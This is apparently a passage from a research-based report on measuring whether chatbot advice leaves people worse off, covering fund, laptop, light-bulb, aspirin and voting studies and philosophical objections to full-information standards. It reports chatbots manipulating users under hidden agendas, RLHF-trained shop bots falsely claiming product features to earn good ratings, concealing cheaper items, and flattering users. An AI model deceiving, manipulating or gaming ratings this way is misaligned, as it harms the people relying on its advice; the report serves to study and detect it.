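| Points below no advice | 12.3 | 39.3 |
| Points below the chatbot promoting the better fund | 58.6 | 46.6 |
| Points below full information | 84.2 | 51.6 |

Compared with no advice, the chatbot seems to have harmed large contributors three times as much as small ones. Under the other two baselines, small contributors appear to have been harmed more. Most small contributors would have chosen the worse fund anyway, so a chatbot that confirmed their mistake could hardly lower their score. But good advice would have helped them most.

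### A large departure rate with a tiny loss

The paper reports how many people chose the worse fund rather than how much money they lost, but the loss follows from its payoff formula. The index multiplies an investment by 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.18 per period on average. The average growth factor is therefore 1.18 + 1.18² + … + 1.18⁶, or about 11.14. For a participant who contributes 45 units, the calculation is

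The 9% fund comes to 0.91 × 43 = 39.13, and the 3% fund comes to 0.97 × 39 = 37.83. The 9% fund is therefore better by 1.30, and the expected loss from choosing the 3% fund is 1.30 × 11.14 ≈ 14.5 units, or 3.6 pence.

For someone who contributes 100 units, the 3% fund is better by (91.18 − 89.18) × 11.14, or about 22.3 units (5.6 pence). In both cases the mistake costs about 2% of the participant's expected payout from the task.

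The same method gives a loss of 8.6 pence, the largest possible in the experiment, for a contribution of 15 units, and less than a tenth of a penny for a contribution of 67. So even if every participant who chose the worse fund had contributed the minimum, a departure rate of 65.6% would have meant an average decision loss of less than 6 pence. A human adviser could earn £2.50 by causing a loss of this size.

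An evaluator should report both figures, because a loss of pennies in an experiment can correspond to a serious loss elsewhere. Losing 2% of a £200,000 pension, for example, would leave a saver £4,000 worse off. But it's hard to know whether people would follow a chatbot as readily with that much at stake. Participants had only a few pence to gain, so they had little reason to check what the chatbot told them. They chose the better fund more often when its advantage was larger, by about 4 percentage points for every 10 units between their contribution and the threshold.

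### Assigned payoffs and fixed requirements

Few real decisions include a dominated option, since most products are better than their rivals in some respect. Experimental economists therefore often assign the payoffs themselves. If a participant earns £3 for choosing a red token and £1 for a blue one, red is the better choice for her during the experiment even if she prefers blue. Economists call this induced value theory, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the key principles for experiments with people.

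Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used assigned payoffs to study markets such as repairs and medicine, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A buyer who stays out of the market earns 1.6. A buyer who enters pays the seller's price and earns 10 if the treatment solves her problem or nothing if it doesn't. The seller learns which problem she has and, in the least regulated version of the market, can give her a cheap treatment that solves only small problems.

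Suppose the price is 3 and the seller always uses the cheap treatment. The buyer can expect 0.5 × (10 − 3) + 0.5 × (0 − 3) = 2 from entering, which is more than the 1.6 she gets by staying out, so she enters. If her problem is big, she gets −3. If she had known her problem and the seller's plan, she would have stayed out, so her decision loss is 1.6 − (−3) = 4.6.

Her decision was still a reasonable bet given what she knew. Erlei's sellers also set prices and choose treatments instead of chatting with buyers, so a loss like this measures the effect of her ignorance and provides little evidence about deceptive conversation. Researchers could add conversation to the same market and score it the same way. In Erlei's experiments, sellers run by language models earned more than human sellers, at the buyers' expense.

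Fixed requirements can replace payoffs. An experimenter could ask participants to buy the cheapest laptop that runs a particular drafting program, which leaves one correct answer. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) used a similar task with five language models as the shoppers. Adding product reviews about features unrelated to the requirements made the models more than twice as likely to choose an inferior product. The increase was 13.5 percentage points for products that broke a requirement and 8.1 points for products that met the requirements but cost more.

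Changing which product the review discussed shifted the choice by about 17 points, while changing criticism to praise shifted it by only about 2. Human shoppers might respond differently. They might also ignore the experimenter's requirements and choose the laptop they would like for themselves, so it helps to pay them for choosing correctly.

The correct answer is much less certain when it rests only on the researchers' judgement. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical problems, each with one option the researchers classed as optimal and three they classed as harmful. Some problems were emotional, such as a conflict with another person, and their harmful options were disengaging, venting and blaming oneself. Participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an AI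 agent with a hidden agenda, and in 12.8% after talking to a neutral agent.

This is good evidence that the agent steered people, but weaker evidence that they ended up worse off, because venting may be what some people need after an argument. No payment or stated requirement determines which option is better here, as one does in the fund experiment.

### Consistency tests

An evaluator can sometimes detect bad decisions without knowing which option is better. In a consistency test, the evaluator gives two groups of people the same decision but changes an irrelevant detail for one group. If the groups choose differently, some people must be choosing badly.

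The test also gives a minimum rate of mistakes, even if nobody has said which answer is right. If the detail is irrelevant, each person has the same full-information choice in both versions, so anyone who would answer the two versions differently must be wrong in at least one of them. Suppose 50% of people choose an option in one version and 20% in the other. Then at least 30% of people would answer the two versions differently, so the two departure rates must add up to at least 30%, and at least one of them must be 15% or higher.

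The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the UK government, ran several such tests with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US for *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI help, and a second had to consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 before answering. A third could choose whether to use a chatbot, and a fourth had one that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

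In one scenario, participants imagined being a taxi driver whose passenger cared only about reaching the airport on time. An accurate app showed that 11% of drivers were late on an industrial route and 15% on an express route. All participants read that they had taken the industrial route. Half read that the trip went smoothly, and half read that a truck held them up and the passenger missed the flight. A single bad trip is a poor reason to switch to a route that is late more often, but without AI, the share who chose the express route next time was 32 percentage points higher after the bad trip than after the smooth one. Among those who had to consult the chatbot, the difference was 10 points.

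In another scenario, a club had booked a hotel room for a meeting and was then offered a better room at the library for free. The share of participants who chose the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when the club had already paid £300 than when it had paid a £30 deposit. With the chatbot, the difference was 16 points. BIT treats this as a test of the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover influence their next decision.

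But the two versions also differed in how much the club still had to pay. The club that had paid only the deposit owed the hotel another £270 on the day, while the club that had paid £300 owed nothing more. Someone with a minor reason to stay at the hotel, such as having already told the members where to go, could sensibly keep the room if it was fully paid for but give it up if £270 was still due. Some of the 29 points may therefore reflect good judgement, so they can't be used to calculate the minimum number of mistakes.

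The chatbot made participants less consistent in a scenario about magazine subscriptions. All of them could choose an online subscription for $59 or a bundle of print and online access for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125, a decoy that offers less than the bundle for the same price. Adding the decoy lowered the share who chose the online subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and about 30 with the chatbot.

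BIT's trials of the chatbot suggest why. Without the decoy, the chatbot could describe the expensive bundle as a pricing trick and favour the cheap subscription. With the decoy, it could correctly warn that the decoy pushed people towards the bundle, and then recommend the bundle. Whether somebody wants a printed magazine is a matter of taste, so no evaluator could have marked either subscription as the right answer, but the consistency test still exposed bad advice.

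The consistency test wouldn't have exposed a chatbot that talked everybody into the $125 bundle whether or not they saw the decoy, because the two groups would have made identical choices and the chatbot would have received a perfect score. Consistency tests therefore work better for finding confused advice than for finding a seller's chatbot that always pushes the same product.

People can also disagree about which details are irrelevant. BIT asked participants whether it was morally acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man off a bridge. The reflective chatbot brought people's answers to the two cases closer together. This is an improvement only if the difference between switching a track and pushing a man doesn't matter morally, and BIT notes that a follower of Kant would say it does.

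BIT's results need some caution. The choices were hypothetical, and 70% of participants who had to use the chatbot finished the survey, compared with 94% of those who used no AI. The people who dropped out differed from those who finished, and under BIT's worst-case assumptions about them, some of the results could shrink a great deal or even reverse.

### Limits of a built-in right answer

These tasks are artificial, but people do meet dominated options outside experiments. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that investors buy index funds with needlessly high fees and that brokers sell clients the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities. They propose a check for financial advice. If two products offer equivalent benefits and one never pays more than the other and sometimes pays less, a firm shouldn't recommend the inferior one unless it records a reason specific to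 the client. A regulator could apply this check to a chatbot's recommendations without running an experiment. The check wouldn't cover the more common choice between two funds that track different indices.

The fund experiment also can't show how often chatbots mislead people when nobody has told them to promote anything. Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied advice given without such instructions, with 1,500 participants and 30 decisions. Their chatbot flattered people and tended to offer points in favour of whatever they were already inclined to do. On average, its advice moved people away from the choice they were leaning towards, though most of the experts surveyed had expected the opposite. A chatbot's effect when told to steer people is therefore a poor predictor of its effect without that instruction, and the same model may need both tests.

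Tasks of this kind are least suited to decisions that depend on a person's values. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some of the 572 participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give.

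Suppose it had, and the average donation had risen from £30 to £50. The experimenters would have known that the advice had influenced people, but not whether it had misled anyone. Giving away £50 may be a mistake for someone who is behind on the rent and right for someone who has been meaning to give more. The rules of the lottery are the same for both people, so the evaluator would have to learn from each of them what they would have chosen with all the facts.

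## Finding out what informed users would choose

The most direct way to learn what someone would have chosen with all the facts is to give them the facts and let them choose again, which is called an informed re-choice. After the architecture student has bought laptop A, the evaluator tells her that her drafting program won't run on it, offers her both laptops at the original prices and records which one she takes. If she takes B, her switch counts toward the departure rate. But she might keep A because the university's computers run the program and she wants something light to carry, in which case an evaluator who had marked B as the right answer would have been wrong.

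This method doesn't require anyone to judge what is good for her, but it assumes that only her knowledge of the facts changed between the two choices. By the time she chooses again, she has also had longer to think, has already committed herself once, and may be angry with the chatbot. Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving the facts to a separate group from the start, by looking at what experts with similar needs choose, or by estimating informed choices statistically.

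### A shop chatbot trained on hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let buyers reconsider a purchase after learning the truth about it, to test a new way of training chatbots. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce replies that people like. Customers usually rate a shop's chatbot before their purchase arrives, so the chatbot can earn a good rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks.

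Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating of a chatbot until after a simulated outcome. A large language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy. It then gets information about how the purchases turned out before picking the shop with the better service. The chatbot being trained, a smaller model, learns from 10,000 of these comparisons. For the standard method, Liang and colleagues used the same simulated customer but asked for its verdict straight after the conversations, so neither method trained the chatbot on real people's feedback.

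Each shop offered three products of one type, such as televisions. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each product, while the features were hidden from the customer. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and her payoff was

- 0 if she bought nothing,
- −1 if she bought an item that didn't meet the requirement,
- the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price she paid, if her item did meet it.

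Suppose televisions A and C have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while B is cheaper but lacks 8K. Buying C has a utility of 1, buying A has a utility of 1,438/1,860 ≈ 0.77, and buying B has a utility of −1. The full-information choice is C, so the decision loss is 0.23 for buying A, 1 for buying nothing and 2 for buying B. If none of the three were suitable, the full-information choice would be to buy nothing, and any purchase would have a decision loss of 1.

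With simulated customers, the standard method did badly on this measure. Llama-2-7B trained this way had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average payoff of −0.71. The same model trained on hindsight had a satisfaction of 0.41 and a payoff of 0.18.

The user study involved 200 people in the United States and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on hindsight, both based on another small model, Llama-3-8B. Participants could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price or go straight to a decision, and they had a second chance to ask about anything they had skipped. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

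| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before disclosure | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after disclosure | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the disclosure, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, and their ratings of the one trained on immediate feedback had no detectable relationship with their payoffs. Both groups faced the same scenarios in equal numbers, so with full information they would have earned the same amount on average. The difference in average decision loss therefore equals the difference in average payoff, 0.43 − (−0.16) = 0.59, which is large on a scale where the best possible purchase is worth 1.

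### What a returned item can tell an evaluator

Liang and colleagues call the return rate "regret", but it doesn't measure how much anyone lost. It is closer to a departure rate, though it misses some cases. A customer who leaves without buying because the chatbot falsely told her that no television has 8K resolution has a decision loss of 1, but she has nothing to return.

The return rate also misses people who paid too much for a suitable item. In one simulated conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only A, so the customer bought it, for a payoff of 770/950 ≈ 0.81. A participant in that position would have learned that the dishwasher met her requirement, but not that a cheaper one did too, so she would probably have kept it. The simulated customer in training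 couldn't tell when it had overpaid either, because it received no information about the items it hadn't bought. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that training of this kind might still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

On the other hand, some people may return a good item because they resent the shop. Whether the published averages are evidence of this depends on what the 64% refers to. If a share s of participants bought unsuitable items, the average payoff is at most (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s, even if everyone else made the best possible purchase. An average of −0.16 therefore means that s was at most 58%. If 64% of all participants returned their item, at least 6% must have returned a suitable one. If the 64% covers only those who bought something, every returned item could have been unsuitable.

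A fuller re-choice would show participants the features and prices of all three products, include the people who bought nothing, and let everyone choose again from a shop with no connection to the chatbot. In this study, the payoff rule already determined which item was best, so the returns weren't needed to find the informed choice. Where tastes differ and no such rule exists, the evaluator depends entirely on the re-choice.

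The chatbots in the study were small models from 2024. Liang and colleagues generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so participants couldn't press a chatbot on a vague answer. The 100 people who used each chatbot were reacting to scripts for only ten scenarios. The results are good evidence that those scripts misled people, but they are not a reliable way to estimate how often a current chatbot would mislead people in a free conversation.

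### Choosing light bulbs twice

Economists have more thoroughly tested having people choose again after informing them, though with light bulbs rather than chatbots. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, gave 1,533 people from a nationally representative US panel $10 each to spend on one of two packages of light bulbs. One held four traditional incandescent bulbs. The other held a single compact fluorescent bulb (CFL), which uses a quarter as much electricity as an incandescent and lasts much longer. Each package normally sold for about $4.

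Participants chose between the packages at 15 different pairs of prices, ranging from a free CFL and $10 incandescents to the reverse. The price difference at which someone switches shows how much more she values one package than the other. Most participants then read that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with CFLs, including bulbs and electricity. A control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then made the 15 choices again. One of the 30 choices, picked at random, was real, and participants received the bulbs they had chosen in it.

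With the list of prices, researchers can calculate a decision loss from a user's second choice. Suppose a shopper picks the incandescents when both packages cost $4, but after reading the facts she would pay $3 more for the CFL. By her own informed valuation, her original choice cost her $3. An offer to keep or return the bulbs would have shown only that she had changed her mind.

The information raised the average value people placed on the CFL by $2.30 relative to the control group. At equal prices, about 77% of informed participants took the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The other 23% still wanted incandescents after reading that this would cost them $40 more over eight years. An evaluator who considered only running costs would have counted all of that 23% as mistaken, but some people dislike the light or the slow start of a CFL.

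The control group shows whether asking people twice is enough to change their answers. For about 90% of its members, the second valuation was within $2 of the first, and the average stayed about the same.

Allcott and Taubinsky also checked whether people stick to a first choice to appear consistent. About 15% of participants skipped the first round, read the facts and chose only once. If the other participants had been sticking to their first choices, this group should have valued the CFL more than the others did. It valued the CFL 44 cents less, with a standard error of 76 cents. These results show no sign of sticking, but the margin of error doesn't rule out an effect of up to about a dollar, which wouldn't be small compared with $2.30.

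People can also change their minds easily about a light bulb. Someone who has spent twenty minutes discussing a pension with a chatbot, and has told her husband what she decided, may defend her decision much harder. The experiment also can't show the effects of resentment, because nobody had misled the light-bulb buyers. An evaluator can look for both problems by adding a group that receives the facts before choosing and never talks to the chatbot. If people who choose again still favour the chatbot's recommendation more than this group does, they may be sticking to their first choice. If they avoid it more than this group does, they may be rejecting it out of resentment.

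### Giving the facts to a separate group

That extra group can also serve as the full-information baseline by itself. The evaluator randomly assigns people either to receive the facts before making any decision or to talk to the chatbot, then compares the two groups' choices. Nobody in the informed group has an earlier choice to defend or a grudge to act on. Random assignment also balances tastes across the groups, so the evaluator doesn't have to measure them.

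The drawback is that nobody makes both choices. Where tastes differ, the evaluator can therefore only set limits on the departure rate, much like the limits on how many phone customers a chatbot made worse off. Let p be the share of chatbot users who choose laptop B and q the share of informed people who do. With two options,

|p − q| ≤ departure rate ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

If half of each group chooses B, the departure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Everyone who used the chatbot may have chosen the same laptop they would have chosen if fully informed. Or the chatbot may have led every light traveller to choose B and every user of the drafting program to choose A, though each would have chosen the other laptop if fully informed.

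Group shares can also understate the size of people's mistakes, as Allcott and Taubinsky found by using both methods on the same data. Information raised the CFL's share by 12 points when the two packages were priced equally and by 7 points when the CFL was discounted by $1. The discount alone raised the share by about 10 points. Judged by shares, the information therefore had about the same effect as a 94-cent price cut. But when they compared each person's valuation before and after receiving the information, the average change among people close to switching was $2.11, more than twice as much. They also show mathematically that informed and uninformed groups can buy in the same proportions at every price even when individuals are making large mistakes.

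Results can also depend heavily on where people receive the facts. In a second experiment, Allcott and Taubinsky's research assistants surveyed 1,087 shoppers in four large home-improvement stores. They then showed a random half the running costs of CFLs and incandescents, calculated for the bulbs each shopper planned to buy. Among those who bought bulbs of a suitable type, the information raised the CFL's share by only 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval of −5.0 to +5.8 points. A coupon for a further 20% off CFLs raised their share by about 10 points, so some shoppers hadn't decided what to buy before they arrived.

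Allcott and Taubinsky suggest two explanations. Shoppers in the control group may have picked up similar information from the store itself, or the busier setting may have weakened the effect on those who saw the tablet. If the first is right, ordinary shoppers were already close to their informed choice. If the second is, even the "informed" group wasn't properly informed, so its purchases are a poor baseline for an evaluator.

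### What experts buy for themselves

Some people already know the facts. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, used American households' shopping records to find out what experts buy with their own money. At the time, the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. The average household chose a national brand for 26% of its headache remedies, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

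In the model, a household buys the national brand if it believes the brand's advantages are worth at least the extra price, Δp. Let Δv be what those advantages are actually worth to the household. If Δv is less than Δp, a household that buys the brand has a decision loss of Δp − Δv. For the aspirin, Δp is $4.30, so if Bayer's packaging and familiar name are actually worth 50 cents to a household, its decision loss from buying Bayer is $3.80.

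Nobody can observe Δv directly, so Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that brands are worth the same to experts as to otherwise similar non-experts. They compared households that shopped in the same chain, region and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. Households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician still chose store brands 15 percentage points more often. Occupation also made a sizeable difference among people who weren't currently employed, so staff discounts and free samples can't be the whole explanation.

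Knowledge seems to be what matters. In a survey, the average respondent matched 59% of the headache brands to their active ingredients, while pharmacists matched 89%. Among people who matched all of them and were confident that store brands were just as safe, having a medical job made little difference to what they bought. Working in health care also didn't predict buying store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, but chefs chose store brands for 77% of their purchases of these products, compared with 60% for the average consumer.

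Experts don't always choose the cheaper product. Across 241 types of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. Without this evidence, an evaluator might have assumed that paying more for a national brand was always a mistake.

Experts may still be a misleading standard. Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that pharmacists also know which facts are relevant and how to weigh them, so their purchases reflect expertise as well as information. Believing in a product can also help it work. If people who trust Bayer get more relief from it, telling them that the store brand is identical could leave them worse off.

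Experts' needs can differ from other people's too. A camera that suits a professional photographer may not suit a family on holiday. Experts also don't know facts that only the seller has. A computer scientist would know to ask whether the drafting program runs on laptop A's processor, but if only the shop's database contained the answer, she could make the same mistake as the student.

### Estimating what informed voters would choose

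People want different things from a government, so there are no obvious experts whose votes can stand in for everyone else's. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels instead used surveys from the six US presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to estimate how people would have voted if they were informed. The surveys recorded how people voted, how much they knew about politics, and their social and demographic characteristics.

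The method first estimates how voting varies with knowledge among people who are otherwise similar. In simplified notation, the probability that someone votes for a given candidate is

P = Φ[(1 − k) · xβ₀ + k · xβ₁].

Here x stands for the person's characteristics, such as age, income and religion, and k for political knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights β₀ describe how these characteristics relate to voting among the least informed people, and β₁ does the same for the best informed. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. After fitting the weights to the survey, the researcher sets k to 1 for everybody and recalculates each person's probability. If well-informed union members of a certain age and income vote for a candidate 70% of the time and poorly informed ones 50%, the model gives all of them a 70% chance of voting for that candidate.

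Bartels later summarised the results for general readers in *The Irrational Electorate*. People's actual votes were about halfway between what the model predicted for fully informed voters and what coin tosses would have produced. Some of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but the popular vote still differed from the informed estimate by three percentage points on average. Incumbents generally did much better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats did slightly better.

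These estimates assume that poorly informed people, if they knew more, would vote like well-informed people with the same recorded characteristics. But people who follow politics closely may also differ in personality, in values or in how strongly they identify with a party, and no set of demographic questions captures all of that. If those differences affect both how much people learn and how they vote, the estimated effect of information will wrongly include their influence on votes. Surveying the same people before and after they learn something would be a better test.

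Researchers also have to decide which of a voter's opinions to take as given. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk analysed the same elections in their book *How Voters Decide* and found that about 70% of voters chose the candidate who best matched their own preferences. Bartels calls this a less demanding standard, because it accepts each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and view of the candidates' performance, even though misinformation may have shaped them. An evaluator faces the same decision when a chatbot has persuaded a buyer that battery life matters more than anything else in a laptop. If the evaluator accepts that priority as the buyer's own taste, the evaluator may find nothing wrong with the purchase.

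Researchers can check a statistical estimate against voters' own judgements. *Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk, 1997) reports that survey data predicted reasonably well which vote people themselves judged correct for them. Once a model has been checked this way, researchers can apply it to populations they couldn't bring into a laboratory. In *Do We Live in a "Post-Truth" Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij used this kind of modelling on US election surveys from 2004 to 2016 to examine whether the gap between actual and estimated informed preferences had changed.

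The method would be much less useful for catching a chatbot that hides a fact from everyone, because its predictions of informed choices are based on the people in the data who are already informed. If no customer has found out about laptop A's processor, even the most knowledgeable customers will have bought it, and the model will predict that informed customers buy A. The evaluator also has to measure people's knowledge before they talk to the chatbot. Otherwise, someone who has absorbed all of its misleading claims might be counted as well informed.

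### Which facts to reveal, and how many

In an informed re-choice or a separate informed group, the researcher writes the message meant to inform people, and that message can steer them too. If the student learns about laptop A's processor but not laptop B's noisy fan, she will probably choose B. The researcher would then record a departure that their own omission partly caused.

Allcott and Taubinsky tested for this by varying the facts. Some participants read only about the money that CFLs save. Others also read that CFLs contain mercury, need special disposal and take longer to warm up. The favourable version raised the value participants placed on the CFL by 35 cents more than the balanced one did, with a standard error of 56 cents, so the choice of facts made no detectable difference. Participants may also guess what the researcher wants and go along with it. The comparison helps with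 this problem too, because people who have just read about mercury are less likely to think that the researcher wants them to buy a CFL.

A chatbot evaluator could do something similar by having one person choose the facts in favour of each product and another choose the facts against it, ideally before either reads the chatbot's conversations. If they read the conversations first, they may concentrate on what the chatbot left out and forget the facts it stated correctly.

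Adding more facts reduces the risk of a slanted selection but makes the message harder to absorb. Someone given a forty-page phone contract has every fact about the plan but may choose no better than before. Some people didn't take in even the light-bulb message, which was a single screen with a graph and an audio recording. In a quiz, participants had to give the difference between $56 and $16, both shown on the screen, and 64% got it right the first time. After a second attempt and then being told the answer, 11% still hadn't entered it.

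In a survey at the end of the experiment, only about 30% of those who had read the message gave the same figure for the CFL's electricity savings as the message did. The information raised the value of the CFL for this group by 34% more than it did for readers as a whole. These people may already have been more interested in saving money, but the result suggests that the average effect of $2.30 understates the effect of fully understood information. Allcott and Taubinsky interpret that average as a measure of people's mistakes, which assumes that the message informed everyone completely and had no other effect. They describe this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

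Quizzes and balanced messages can bring people closer to being fully informed, though some philosophers have doubted whether full information is the right standard. If an evaluator accepts that standard, the best method depends mainly on whether people can choose twice and on who already knows the facts.

| Decision | Suitable method | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| A small purchase that depends on taste and is easy to reverse, such as light bulbs | Informed re-choice, with a control group that learns nothing relevant | Whether people stick to their first choice |
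| A purchase made on the advice of a chatbot that may have misled the buyer | Informed re-choice, plus a separate group that gets the facts and never meets the chatbot | Whether buyers reject a good product out of resentment |
| A decision that people will feel bound to defend, such as a pension plan | A separate group that gets the facts first | Whether the group understood the facts, and how wide the limits on the departure rate are |
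| A technical product that most people use for the same purpose, such as painkillers | Experts' own purchases | Whether the experts have the same needs and know the hidden facts |
| A decision by a whole population, such as an election | A statistical estimate from survey data | Whether well-informed people differ in ways the survey didn't record |

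## Objections to full information as a standard

Long before anyone applied it to chatbots, philosophers proposed something like the full-information baseline to explain what makes something good for a person. Getting what you want doesn't always benefit you, because you may want it only out of ignorance or confusion. On a full-information account, what is good for you is roughly what you would want if you knew all the facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly pictured all the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

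Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, and clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who reasons perfectly and has complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. What is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids. The test isn't what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because the two have different needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for instance.

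The philosopher David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why informed desires should carry more weight than actual ones. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the one she would get. The architecture student made the same kind of mistake when she bought laptop A.

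An evaluator who tells the student about the processor makes her slightly more like the fully informed Lonnie-Plus. Most of the objections concern what would happen if someone tried to give a person full information.

### Lives that nobody can compare

David Sobel argued in an earlier article, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, a fully informed adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences can't be combined in one mind. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

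Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the argument on LessWrong, distinguishes two ways around this. A "serial" adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, but she then experiences the later lives with memories that the people whose lives they are wouldn't have. An "amnesia" adviser forgets each life before starting the next. She gets the experiences right, but her judgements may differ between occasions, and it is unclear which should count.

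Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, you can taste licorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. Choosing between a life spent caring how other people feel and one spent stubbornly ignoring it is harder than choosing a flavor, because you are also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no stable personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

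Even if the objection succeeds, many comparisons are unaffected. One reader of Gwern's post pointed out that a day with a good book is plainly better than a day under attack from angry baboons. Similarly, the student can choose a laptop without living two lives. She needs one fact about a processor, and learning it won't change what she cares about.

The objection is much more serious for a chatbot that gives career advice. Suppose a lawyer asks whether to retrain as a nurse. No message can convey what ten years on a hospital ward would be like for the person she would be by then. Surveying experienced nurses wouldn't show what she would decide if fully informed, because the work has shaped what they value and many who hated it have left.

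### Statistics and patients' stories

Medical decisions are a harder test because much of the relevant information is available, but people can receive it in very different forms. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of every 100 patients who had surgery, 90 lived through the operation and recovery, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five. Of every 100 who had radiation, all lived through the treatment, but 77 were alive after one year and 22 after five.

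A patient might read these figures and choose surgery for the better chance of living five years. She might well choose radiation if she instead watched a widow describe how her husband died after the operation, and then a man describe how smoothly his radiation treatment went. Both accounts are true and consistent with the figures.

The same facts can reach a person in different orders and with different degrees of vividness, which may leave her with different desires. David Velleman raised this kind of objection against Brandt in 1988. Knowing everything would also require a very different mind from hers. Many different changes could produce such a mind, so there may be several fully informed versions of her who disagree.

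A patient's video account may convey what breathlessness after lung surgery is like, which a survival rate can't. But patients can learn almost nothing from two accounts about how often each outcome occurs. Patients who have only the figures or only the videos therefore lack some information, so an evaluator can't solve the problem by declaring the statistics neutral and the videos biased.

Railton saw part of this difficulty. He thought we can often say how someone's desires would respond to a small change in belief, and that a series of such changes might take us to full information. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called "a big 'if'". David Sobel describes how a careful ice-cream tasting deals with order, by cleansing the palate between flavours and varying which one comes first. An evaluator can also vary the order of the facts, but nobody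 can remove the effect of watching the widow before a patient considers the next fact.

A more basic objection comes from psychologists, who have found that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. McNeil and colleagues gave some participants the survival figures above and others the equivalent numbers of deaths. For surgery, 10 patients died during the operation or recovery, 32 had died by the end of one year and 66 by the end of five. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1986 that 18% chose radiation after reading about survival, compared with 44% after reading about deaths. The effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients.

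The choices were hypothetical, and actual cancer patients may think longer. But the two descriptions contain the same information, so more facts wouldn't settle which choice is the informed one. If the patient had no preference before she saw the figures, an evaluator who says she departed from her full-information choice is only comparing the effect of the chatbot's presentation with the effect of the evaluator's own.

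Steady answers don't rule this out. Most of Allcott and Taubinsky's control group gave light bulbs nearly the same value twice, which might suggest they knew what the bulbs were worth to them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would pay a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number for each of several products. Students with higher digits offered more money for the products. Yet nearly all of the students offered more for the better of two wines, so people can start from an arbitrary number and still be quite consistent afterwards.

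This doubt matters most where people have to give up one good thing for another, as when the cancer patient accepts a risk of early death for a better chance of living five years. In the experiment with two investment funds, participants needed only to prefer more money to less. Presenting the fees differently could still confuse them, but it couldn't change which choice was the mistake.

### An adviser with different tastes

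Full information might also change a person so much that she has no reason to take her informed self's advice. In Rosati's example, which Norlin retells, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy to fully understand the friends' discomfort. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive version of her wants. Likewise, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would enjoy it.

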